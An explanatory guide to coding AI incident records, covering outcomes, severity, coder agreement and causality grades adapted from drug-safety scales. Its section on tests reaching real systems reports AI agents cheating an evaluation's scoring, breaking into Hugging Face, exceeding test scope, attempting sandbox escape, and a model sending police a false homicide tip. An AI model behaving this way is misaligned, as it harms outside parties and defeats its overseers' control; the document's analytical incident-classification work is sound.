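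| Causality grade | A grade, or "not applicable" | Needed only when the outcome is harm |

A near miss requires a particular party who would probably have suffered harm if nothing had intervened. If a robot shuts itself down before it can injure a worker beside it, the event is a near miss in which a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The same shutdown in an empty, locked cage has the outcome "none".

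In this scheme, a demonstration is a record whose setting is a laboratory or live-product test and whose outcome is "none". An analyst can also use the fields to approximate other definitions. The AIID's incidents are roughly the harms plus the near misses that a built-in safeguard did not stop, and the OECD's incidents are the harms alone.

It helps to note in the evidence field which point each source supports, because a source can be strong on one point and weak on another. A controlled test may prove that a weakness exists without showing whether anyone was harmed, while a lawsuit may describe an injury in detail but offer only speculation about what the software did. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice in Goals, Methods, and Failures, one of the AIID's classification schemes. Annotators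 mark each technical detail as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage that supports it, so that later editors can upgrade or downgrade the label.

Press reports give especially little detail about incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a bank account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this material, such as the agent's written reasoning. If an agent sends a customer's data to a stranger, a news story can establish the leak, but probably only the logs would show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or obeyed a malicious command hidden in a web page.

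### Comparison with medication errors

Hospitals have long coded harmless errors alongside fatal ones. One widely used scale, the index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), has nine categories.

| Category | Meaning | Closest outcome in the AI record |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | None |
| B | An error occurs but does not reach the patient | Near miss, if a particular patient was about to receive the drug |
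| C | The error reaches the patient and causes no harm | None, or near miss if harm was close |
| D | The patient needs monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Near miss |
| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | Harm |
| F | Temporary harm that causes or prolongs a hospital stay | Harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Harm |
| H | The patient needs treatment to stay alive | Harm |
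| I | Death | Harm |

A pharmacy that keeps similar-looking bottles on the same shelf has a category A problem, much like a published vulnerability. If a pharmacist then picks up the wrong bottle, but a barcode scanner rejects it or a colleague notices the mistake, the error is category B. The index therefore includes contained failures that the AIID's rule would usually exclude, and it classifies them the same way whether a machine or a person stopped them.

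The index also distinguishes an error that never reached the patient from one that did but happened to cause no harm. The three outcomes in the AI record are coarser, so the note on what stopped a near miss matters. When a driverless car runs a red light at an empty crossing, every safeguard has failed and only chance has prevented a collision. An engineer would worry more about that car than about one whose emergency brake worked.

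In other respects, a single letter is poorly suited to coding AI incidents. Categories E to I include errors that "may have contributed to" the harm, so a death in category I might have had another cause. The AI record uses the causality grade to show that uncertainty. The letters also rank only bodily harm to a patient, so they can't be used to code a stolen bank balance or a misled court.

### Rating severity

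The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a broader severity scale, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. It has 13 types of harm, from physical injury to damage to people's grasp of the facts, with five levels for each type from Negligible to Catastrophic. The Negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a court filing with an invented citation is rated Negligible for physical harm even though it injured nobody. A search of the tracker for "at least negligible" physical harm would therefore return all 1,600 incidents.

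A coder should keep "none reported" separate from the lowest level of real harm. "Unknown" should also have its own category, because a news story about a hijacked account may not mention whether the owner lost money.

Some of the tracker's ratings also go beyond what the sources reported. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export from the tracker in which each incident has three ratings for each of ten harm types: direct severity, indirect severity, and severity inferred from the incident information. Inferred severity may be useful for planning, but adding it to reported severity would mix what happened with a model's estimate of what probably happened.

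Severity scales can describe harm that never happened. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used World Health Organization categories (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) to rate the potential harm of deliberately wrong medical steps. A rating of "death" in that dataset means the advice could kill a patient, not that it did. A coder who imports such a test should leave the severity field empty and put the potential severity in a note.

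The AI record has few rating levels because experts often disagree on finer ones. If the coder also writes down the facts behind a rating, such as $4,000 lost or two nights in hospital, another coder can apply a different scale without going back to the sources.

### Five examples

The table after these short descriptions codes all five examples in full.

- **Stop sign:** Researchers put stickers on a stop sign, show that an image model misreads it, and publish a paper.
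- **Speech recognition:** Stanford researchers run recorded interviews through commercial speech-recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate is 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Allmendinger and colleagues include this real study, from 2020, in their dataset.
- **Draft citation:** A lawyer uses a chatbot to write a brief. On the day before filing, a colleague checks the citations and deletes a case that doesn't exist.
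- **Filed citation:** Another lawyer files a similar brief. The opposing side spends six hours looking for the invented case, and the lawyer admits using a chatbot and files a correction.
- **Instagram accounts:** Hackers use Meta's support assistant to take over accounts, as described above.

| Example | Setting | Affected party | Outcome | Severity | Type of evidence | Causality grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
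| Stop sign | Laboratory | None | None | Not applicable | Controlled test | Not applicable |
| Speech recognition | Test on a live product | None identified | None | Not applicable | Controlled test | Not applicable |
| Draft citation | Ordinary use | The client and the court, nearly | Near miss, stopped by the firm's own check | Not applicable | Internal records | Not applicable |
| Filed citation | Ordinary use | The opposing side and the court | Harm | Minor: six hours' work and a corrected filing | Admission; court record | Probable |
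| Instagram accounts | Ordinary use | Account holders | Harm | Moderate: lost control of accounts, some defaced | Independent reporting | Probable |

The two causality grades are provisional, since grading needs a closer look at other possible causes.

The chatbot made the same mistake in both legal examples, which differ only in the colleague's check. The AIID would normally treat the draft as a product error or an issue. In the AI record, it is a near miss because the brief would have reached a court a day later. If the lawyer had only been collecting ideas, with no filing planned, the outcome would be "none".

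The Stanford speech-recognition study is the hardest to code. It measured transcripts of research interviews and did not follow any customer, yet Allmendinger and colleagues treat it as an incident that harmed a group of people. They do the same with a study in which emotion-recognition software rated Black basketball players' faces as more negative than white players' faces. Their reasoning is understandable, because the speech-recognition products were on sale and Black customers very probably had the same trouble with them. If a voice-controlled phone later fails to call an ambulance for a Black user, that event needs its own record, linked to the study.

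### Where one incident ends

The reports attached to an AIID incident can include later lawsuits, recalls and regulators' findings about the same event. If a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator investigates three months later, the database should have two reports and one incident.

Atherton and McGregor want editors to be strict about when they call a repeat of a known incident a "variant". If the system involved in either event is unknown, an editor should usually link the two as "related" instead.

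A coordinated campaign can be a single incident if the same people used the same tools against the same targets for one purpose. Part of the campaign can also have its own record if it has, say, a separate victim and date. For example, the AIID has one record for a broad Russian disinformation effort against Western support for Ukraine and another for a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Editors should not create a record for every post. Coders should mark which records belong to a larger one, because an analyst who counts both the campaign and its parts will count some harm twice.

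Aggregate claims are harder to code. The AIID's current rule is to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifiable events. Paeth and colleagues explain why the boundary is often unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families, and some children went into foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A single entry for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot covers more than a dozen fatal accidents because the reports didn't give enough detail to separate them.

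These choices can greatly change a total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and the OECD's monitor for chatbot conversations about self-harm. The 12 AIID records for 2025 had an estimated harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of it came from two general accounts, one of which repeated OpenAI's figures on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD search produced 77 matches for the same year, and three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts.

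Software can do some of this sorting. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor by grouping records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then used a language model to identify which ones described the same event. They instructed the model to keep records apart when in doubt, to avoid erasing incidents, even if that left duplicates. That is sensible for finding cases, but the resulting total of 9,001 incidents probably still includes some duplicates. Where the researchers knew both when a harm began and the date in the database, the median gap was 117 days, so a first news story and a later lawsuit about the same event can easily fall outside the 45-day limit.

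### How well coders agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 records "harm" and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

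| Study | What coders judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Severity, 10 incidents | 0.31 | Several models reached or beat 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Risk level under the EU AI Act, 10 incidents | 0.56 | Below 0 for four of eight models at first |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a record concerned injury or damage from self-driving vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
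| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a record concerned chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Several labels, 100 incidents | Not measured; one human coder | 0.92 |

The MIT figures are a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and some samples are tiny. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model that identified which work tasks an incident involved had a kappa of 0.76 against two researchers' agreed answers. This was lower than the agreement between the two researchers.

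Annotators disagree partly because the sources leave things out. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced but did not remove the differences between annotators using CSET's harm framework, in part because annotators have different cultural and personal experience. Intangible harm was particularly hard to code because it is often unclear whether the harm occurred or merely could have.

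A high kappa doesn't mean that the labels are right, because two coders who follow the same instructions can make the same mistake. The labels from the model that Allmendinger and colleagues used closely matched a human coder's, yet their dataset includes the two research tests as incidents. They screened the OECD's records for actual harm but accepted records that the AIID and AIAAIC had already curated, which is probably how the tests got in.

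*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the language-model pipeline that became the MIT tracker. The tracker's makers describe its agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts, which is a low standard for severity. In the June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative improved the weak results on EU risk levels by rewriting the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the human reviewers on all five classification schemes. But the team tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to write them, so the result may not hold for others. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

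The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer three times in a row. On average, Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 69%. A coder who runs an inconsistent model a second time on the same reports could get a different dataset.

Classifiers have the most trouble identifying realized harm when it is rare. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) compared a language model's labels for mentions of AI in company reports with human labels. The model labeled 40 passages as describing harm, and all 40 labels were wrong. Even a good classifier can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 news articles describe realized harm, and a model finds 95 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 293 articles, of which 198 are false alarms.

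A person can read 293 articles in a few days and remove the false alarms. Checking a random sample of the other 9,707 gives an estimate of how many real harms the model missed. The published dataset should include the level of agreement between coders for each field, because they may agree almost perfectly on an event's setting and hardly at all on its severity.

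## Tests that reach real systems, and prototypes mistaken for attacks

A safety test can harm people outside the laboratory, and an apparent crime can turn out to be a research prototype that hurt nobody. A coder who classifies events only by setting, or only by intent, will misfile some of these cases. The five cases below are difficult for this reason, but most of the difficulty goes away if the coder records setting, affected party and outcome separately.

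### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity evaluation in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep software away from outside systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated their behaviour with the safety organisation Redwood Research, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. They found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

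Accounts of the agents' motive differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. METR later concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. According to METR's report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

Commentators also disagreed about how to classify the hacking. The OECD monitor's software grouped hacking by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models into one record, *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), and labelled it an incident because models that "went rogue" had done direct harm. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) stressed that OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately testing their models with relaxed safeguards. The models attacked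 real systems while trying to complete those tests, and experts interviewed by Axios blamed badly built test environments.

Axios' account helps explain why the break-in happened and how to prevent another, but it doesn't change who was affected. Hugging Face was not part of the test, and OpenAI's agents got into its systems without permission. The setting is therefore "laboratory", the affected party is Hugging Face, and the outcome is "harm" (unauthorised access). The agents' attempts to fool the scoring system affected only OpenAI's own evaluation, so the outcome would have been "none" if they had done nothing else.

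The attack is also one incident, however many agents took part, so the numbers 1,200 and 700 belong in a note. The OECD chose a reasonable outcome for its record but merged events from three companies, which a coder should separate if they had different victims.

Tests can also affect outsiders without the model escaping its test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's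 intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

All of these events took place in a laboratory setting and involved outside parties. Recording whether the connection came from an escape, a mistake or a decision is useful alongside the setting, because each needs a different fix. The nine runs are not necessarily nine incidents, because two runs might have affected the same organisation as part of one episode, and one run might have affected several organisations.

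### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a message, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), in which it claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

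Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

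Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts the tip among several cases that together had "minimal real-world impact". The police, however, called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Neither description establishes the outcome. Anthropic was assessing its own conduct, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a primary source can be authoritative about what an institution did but self-protective about responsibility. The police described what is at stake in such cases but did not report that this tip had misled a detective.

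The setting is again a laboratory, with a note that the test used live websites. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, but Anthropic was running it in an exercise of its own, and "test on a live product" better fits tests of the service that customers use. The affected party is the Philadelphia Police Department, and perhaps the victim's family.

"Near miss" is probably the best outcome code. The message reached a real police system, and a detective who received it might well have spent time on a witness who did not exist. Spam marking from outside Anthropic's system prevented that, so the event should also meet the AIID's requirement for an outside intervention.

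The outcome could reasonably be coded as "harm" instead. The AI scribe's false entry in Rebecca Green's medical record counts as harm, and the tip put a false entry in a police record. But Green's entry concerned an identifiable patient and caused her distress, while the tip sat unread among spam. If the police later reported that officers had spent 10 hours tracing it, a coder should change the outcome to "harm" and rate the severity as minor.

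### Tens of thousands of "incidents"

A single news report can also combine thousands of tests with a few real events. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", meaning occasions when a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The number includes internal tests and real-world events, successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some exercises in which the companies tried to make models misbehave. Mills's unnamed sources knew of no real-world harm from most of these incidents.

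The article includes that information, but retellings can easily omit it. The headline of Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) kept the number and added that some incidents involved government sites. Both statements can be true, but a reader could easily conclude that attacks on real websites make up much of the total.

Mills gives an example of how tests can produce such a number. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, and AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts without affecting any outsiders. The calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic designed those experiments so that the model could not solve the task without escaping.

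The total is an aggregate claim, so a coder should not enter it as one incident, and certainly not as 10,000, but can keep the article as a source with the number in a note. Each event that Mills names needs its own record. For example, OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. The users and the agency are identifiable outside parties, and the outcome in both cases is harm. Mills does not make the setting clear, so it should stay "unknown" until a better source specifies it.

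METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* handles a mixed collection better because it reports where each group of cases came from. Some are examples METR selected from more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own evaluations. Another 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of these occurred during real use. Companies shared two more anonymously. Readers still can't tell from these groups who was harmed. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its models, and an agent that misbehaves while doing real work for its own developer may affect nobody else.

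### PromptLock

On 26 August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It reported no victims, and it said from the start that the software looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. Many headlines repeated "first AI-powered ransomware" without that qualification.

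On 3 September, ESET added an update saying that academic researchers had contacted the company and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. New York University's Tandon School of Engineering then explained that its researchers had built the software for a study called *Ransomware 3.0* and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. The university said the software would not work outside the laboratory.

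A database with a single label would have had to change "attack" to "research". With separate fields, the correction is much smaller:

| Field | After ESET's announcement | After the university's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Unknown | Laboratory |
| Affected party | None identified | None |
| Outcome | None known | None |
| Type of evidence | A security company's analysis of the files | The same analysis, the academic study and the authors' admission |

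A careful coder would have recorded the outcome correctly in August, because a file's presence on a scanning service is not evidence that anyone used it on a victim. The main mistake that coder could still have made was to guess that criminals wrote the file and enter "ordinary use", the value for real attacks.

Security staff may have spent time preparing for an attack that did not exist. That lost time does not make PromptLock a harm event, because staff would have been reacting to the announcement and not to anything the prototype did.

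### Researchers posing as users

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, a report on ChatGPT. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for a girl the researchers had invented. They also repeated their questions to collect 1,200 responses and classified more than half as harmful.

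The record lists a test on a live product, with no affected party and an outcome of "none". The 1,200 responses went to researchers who knew they were running a test, so they are evidence of how the product behaves and do not show that 600 or more children were injured. Real teenagers use the same service and may well receive similar answers. If one of them acts on such an answer, that event needs its own record.

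A test is coded differently when it involves people who don't know they are part of it. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,000 comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members. Some of the comments were written as if by invented people with painful personal histories. The researchers wanted to measure persuasion and didn't intend to hurt anyone, but the members were identifiable outsiders, and the forum's moderators complained that the experiment had manipulated members without their consent. The setting is still coded as a test, and the affected party is the forum's members. "Harm" is a defensible code for the outcome, with a note that the harm is intangible and its severity is disputed.

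### Why effects decide the code

The five cases suggest that an activity's effects on outside parties, rather than its purpose, determine whether it counts as a realized harm. An outside party is anyone who neither ran the test nor agreed to bear its effects. An event is a demonstration if its effects stayed with the testers and willing participants, and a harm event if they reached an outsider, unless something intervened in time to prevent harm, which makes it a near miss.

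| Case | Setting | Affected party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Laboratory; agents escaped | Hugging Face | Harm |
| False murder tip | Laboratory; live websites | Philadelphia police | Near miss |
| Axios total | Mixed | Mostly unknown | Not codable as one event |
| PromptLock | Laboratory | None | None |
| ChatGPT test with invented teenagers | Test on a live product | None | None |

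Agreeing to a test covers only the systems included in that agreement. Suppose a bank hires a security team to attack a copy of its network, and the team's AI agent deletes 300 real customer accounts by mistake. The bank agreed only to an attack on the copy, and its customers did not agree to any test. Both therefore count as outside parties here, even though the bank paid for the test.

Purpose is a poor basis for the code partly because people disagree about whose purpose matters. At Hugging Face, OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, while the agents seem to have wanted information about the scoring. The investigators' account of the agents' motive differed from the first account, but Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way. Purpose is also easy to claim after the fact. For example, a company whose agent damages a customer's files could call the deployment a trial.

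One objection is that the rule could discourage testing, as California's SB 53 might have without its exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception. But a law that imposes a duty to report serves a different purpose from a database that describes what happened. The setting field also protects careful testers to some extent, because analysts studying harms from products in ordinary use can exclude everything that happened in a test.

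A harder objection is that the rule makes the code depend on luck. If an agent takes the same steps in a sealed test and in one connected to the internet by mistake, it is equally dangerous in both, but the first is coded as a demonstration because only the second has a victim. This is true, and it makes incident counts a bad measure of a model's tendencies. Anyone studying how often models exceed their instructions should look at the conduct in all 43 of the UK institute's runs, including those that affected nobody, while a count of injured parties needs only the runs that affected someone.

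### Correcting a record

The origin of an event often becomes known only after a database has recorded it. If later reporting undermines a central premise of a record, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause adding sources or revise the record to show the uncertainty. The editors may eventually need to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection. They should correct errors openly and use an editor's note to explain any change to what the incident covers.

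Reclassifying a record as an issue is usually better than deleting it. If an editor deletes the PromptLock record, the old headlines remain online, and a volunteer who finds one next year will search the database, see nothing and submit it again. Keeping the record, with its original number and sources, prevents this. The AIID already does something similar with duplicates by redirecting a retired number to the record that replaced it.

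A coder can make the correction in five steps:

1. Check the new account. For PromptLock, the security company and the university both linked the samples to the study. A suspect's own claim to be a researcher would be much weaker evidence.
2. Change only the fields that the new evidence affects. If the New York prototype had escaped and locked a hospital's files, its origin would change the setting to "laboratory" and leave the hospital and the harm in place.
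3. Add a dated note with the old value, the new value and the source, such as "September 2025: setting changed from unknown to laboratory after ESET and New York University identified a research prototype."
4. Correct any published totals that included the record, and tell the people who maintain datasets copied from it. An export made before the correction will still contain the mistake.
5. Open a new record if the facts change again. If criminals adapt a published prototype and attack someone, that is a separate event with its own date and victim.

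Corrections can also lead to a test being reclassified as an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The company found no other case of similar or greater severity.

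The AIID dates an incident by when it happened, so the fourth break-in counts toward January, not September, when Anthropic published it. A count for early 2026 can therefore rise months later. An analyst comparing two periods should give the date of the data and expect the more recent period to be less complete.

The false murder tip came to light on 28 September, 19 days after Anthropic had published the result of that search. For 72 days, the only trace of the tip on Anthropic's side was an unnoticed entry in its test logs. The published result covered cases at least as severe as the break-ins, and the company considers the tip much less serious, so the two don't contradict each other. Still, an outcome of "none" in a test record means only that nobody has found an outside effect so far, and coders should note who looked, when, and for what kind of harm.

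## Grading whether the AI system caused the harm

The last field in the AI record is the causality grade, which a coder fills in only when the outcome is harm. The coder grades how likely it is that the AI system contributed to the harm in that particular case, not whether AI was merely involved or who is responsible.

When a patient dies after a hospital's triage tool rated the case as low priority, the tool's log can settle whether AI was involved, because it shows whether the tool produced the rating. Whether the tool contributed to the death is harder to judge. If the illness would have killed the patient even with immediate treatment, the tool was involved but did not contribute. Responsibility depends on further facts, such as whether the vendor had warned the hospital about patients of this kind, and a court may need years to decide it. Atherton and McGregor likewise remind AIID editors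 that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that it was defective or that its developer broke the law.

### The WHO-UMC categories

Many drug-safety assessors use a scale from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish centre that works with the WHO on drug monitoring. The assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories, without adding up points. The criteria include dechallenge, the effect of stopping the drug, and rechallenge, the effect of resuming it.

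The table summarizes the definitions in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review, and in *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a plan for a drug trial.

| Category | Timing | Other causes | Stopping and resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease and other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response to stopping; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
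| Probable | Reasonable | Disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations | Reasonable response to stopping; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Disease or other drugs could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable, though not impossible | Disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations | Not specified |
| Conditional | More data needed, or already under examination | | |
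| Unassessable | Information insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it | | |

"Certain" also requires the event to be a specific medical disorder or a recognised drug effect, so a vague complaint such as tiredness would not normally qualify.

The case of the invented patient who developed jaundice three weeks after starting a tablet could receive any of these grades. If the patient's skin had instead turned yellow the day before the first dose, the tablet would be an unlikely cause. If the jaundice began after the first dose but the patient also had viral hepatitis, the tablet would be a possible cause. The grade rises to probable if tests rule out hepatitis and gallstones and the jaundice fades after the patient stops the tablet. It could reach certain if the patient later takes the tablet again by mistake and the jaundice returns. The case is conditional while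 the hepatitis test result is pending. An anonymous note that someone "went yellow after a pill" is unassessable.

Few cases include a rechallenge, because doctors rarely give a patient a drug again after it seems to have caused harm. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a positive rechallenge in 0.4% of the cases that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released for 2024 (6,228 of 1,484,350).

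### The Naranjo questionnaire

In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a method that replaces the overall judgement with ten questions and a score. The version below follows LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs. An answer of "do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
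| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it reappear when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in the body at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 |
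| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Totals can range from −4 to +13.

The instructions are stricter than the questions. An assessor can answer yes to question 3 only if the event improved after the patient stopped the drug or received its specific antidote. If the patient got better because of a general treatment, or treatment for an underlying disease, the answer is no. For question 4, the reaction must have unmistakably returned when the patient was given the drug again at a similar dose and by the same route. For question 5, a factor that only made the patient more susceptible does not count as another cause,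 and the assessor can award the 2 points only after systematically searching for other causes and ruling them out.

LiverTox points out that the questionnaire was designed for drug trials, which is why it includes a question about a placebo. In an ordinary case report, several questions have no answer and score 0, which lowers the highest possible total. A new type of AI harm might have no earlier reports, no rechallenge, no record of dose and no previous reaction. It could then score at most 6, from questions 2, 3, 5 and 10, so its highest possible grade would be "probable" even if the evidence on those questions were perfect.

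### How well raters agree

Naranjo's team found that pairs of raters agreed with each other much more closely when they used the questionnaire (kappa 0.69 to 0.86) than when they relied on unaided judgement (kappa 0.21 to 0.37). *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites two later studies that failed to reproduce this advantage. In a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, summarised by LiverTox, two reviewers using the questionnaire agreed on only 45% of cases (kappa 0.17).

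Mouton and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC scale with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart that other researchers had adapted from Naranjo's questions. Four experienced raters in Cape Town assessed 48 hospital cases, with two raters using each method on every case. The raters using the WHO-UMC scale chose the same category in 34 cases (kappa 0.61), and those using the flowchart did so in 22 (kappa 0.27). *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports higher agreement in the flowchart developers' own tests, including a kappa of 0.43 when seven of them assessed 37 published cases.

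A set of explicit questions therefore doesn't guarantee more agreement than a broad judgement. The Cape Town raters had less practice with the flowchart, which may explain part of the gap. But much of their disagreement came from two questions that required clinical judgement, including one about how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event. The odds of rating that likelihood as low were about five times as high for doctors as for pharmacists. Naranjo's team had also found the most disagreement on the question about other causes. Two coders who grade an AI case should each list the alternative causes they considered, so that a third person can see where they disagreed.

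Language models can help with the grading, but they do worst where AI cases are likely to be concentrated. Ha and colleagues gave four models 55 cases from the FDA's database. The cases contained 337 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction, which three experts also graded using the WHO-UMC scale. The experts agreed too little in a first trial run, so they discussed their differences and tried again before the main study, where their kappa was 0.76. Agreement between the models and the experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.64, depending on the model and the instructions.

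The best configuration matched the experts on about 80% of pairs. A program that always answered "unlikely" would have matched them on 61%, because the experts gave that grade to 61% of the pairs. The weakest configuration matched them on only 58%. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored from 0.79 to 0.90 on "certain", "probable" and "unlikely", on a measure where 1 is perfect, but only 0.29 on "possible". It also gave nearly the same answers each time, so repeating the question would not have exposed its errors.

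These cases were unusually tidy, with a start and end date for every drug. A news story about a chatbot rarely has similar detail and often leaves other causes open, which is what the grade "possible" means. Newer models may do better, but a coder should check them on cases of that kind before relying on them. A centre in Porto instead uses a network of probabilities that experts set in advance. Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* that the network cut grading from days to hours and agreed closely with expert judgement.

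### Carrying the criteria over to AI

*Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* applied the WHO-UMC categories to a procedure rather than a medicine, and considered the response to withdrawal only "when applicable". A coder can treat AI cases the same way, as long as they leave any criterion that doesn't apply blank and don't count it as met.

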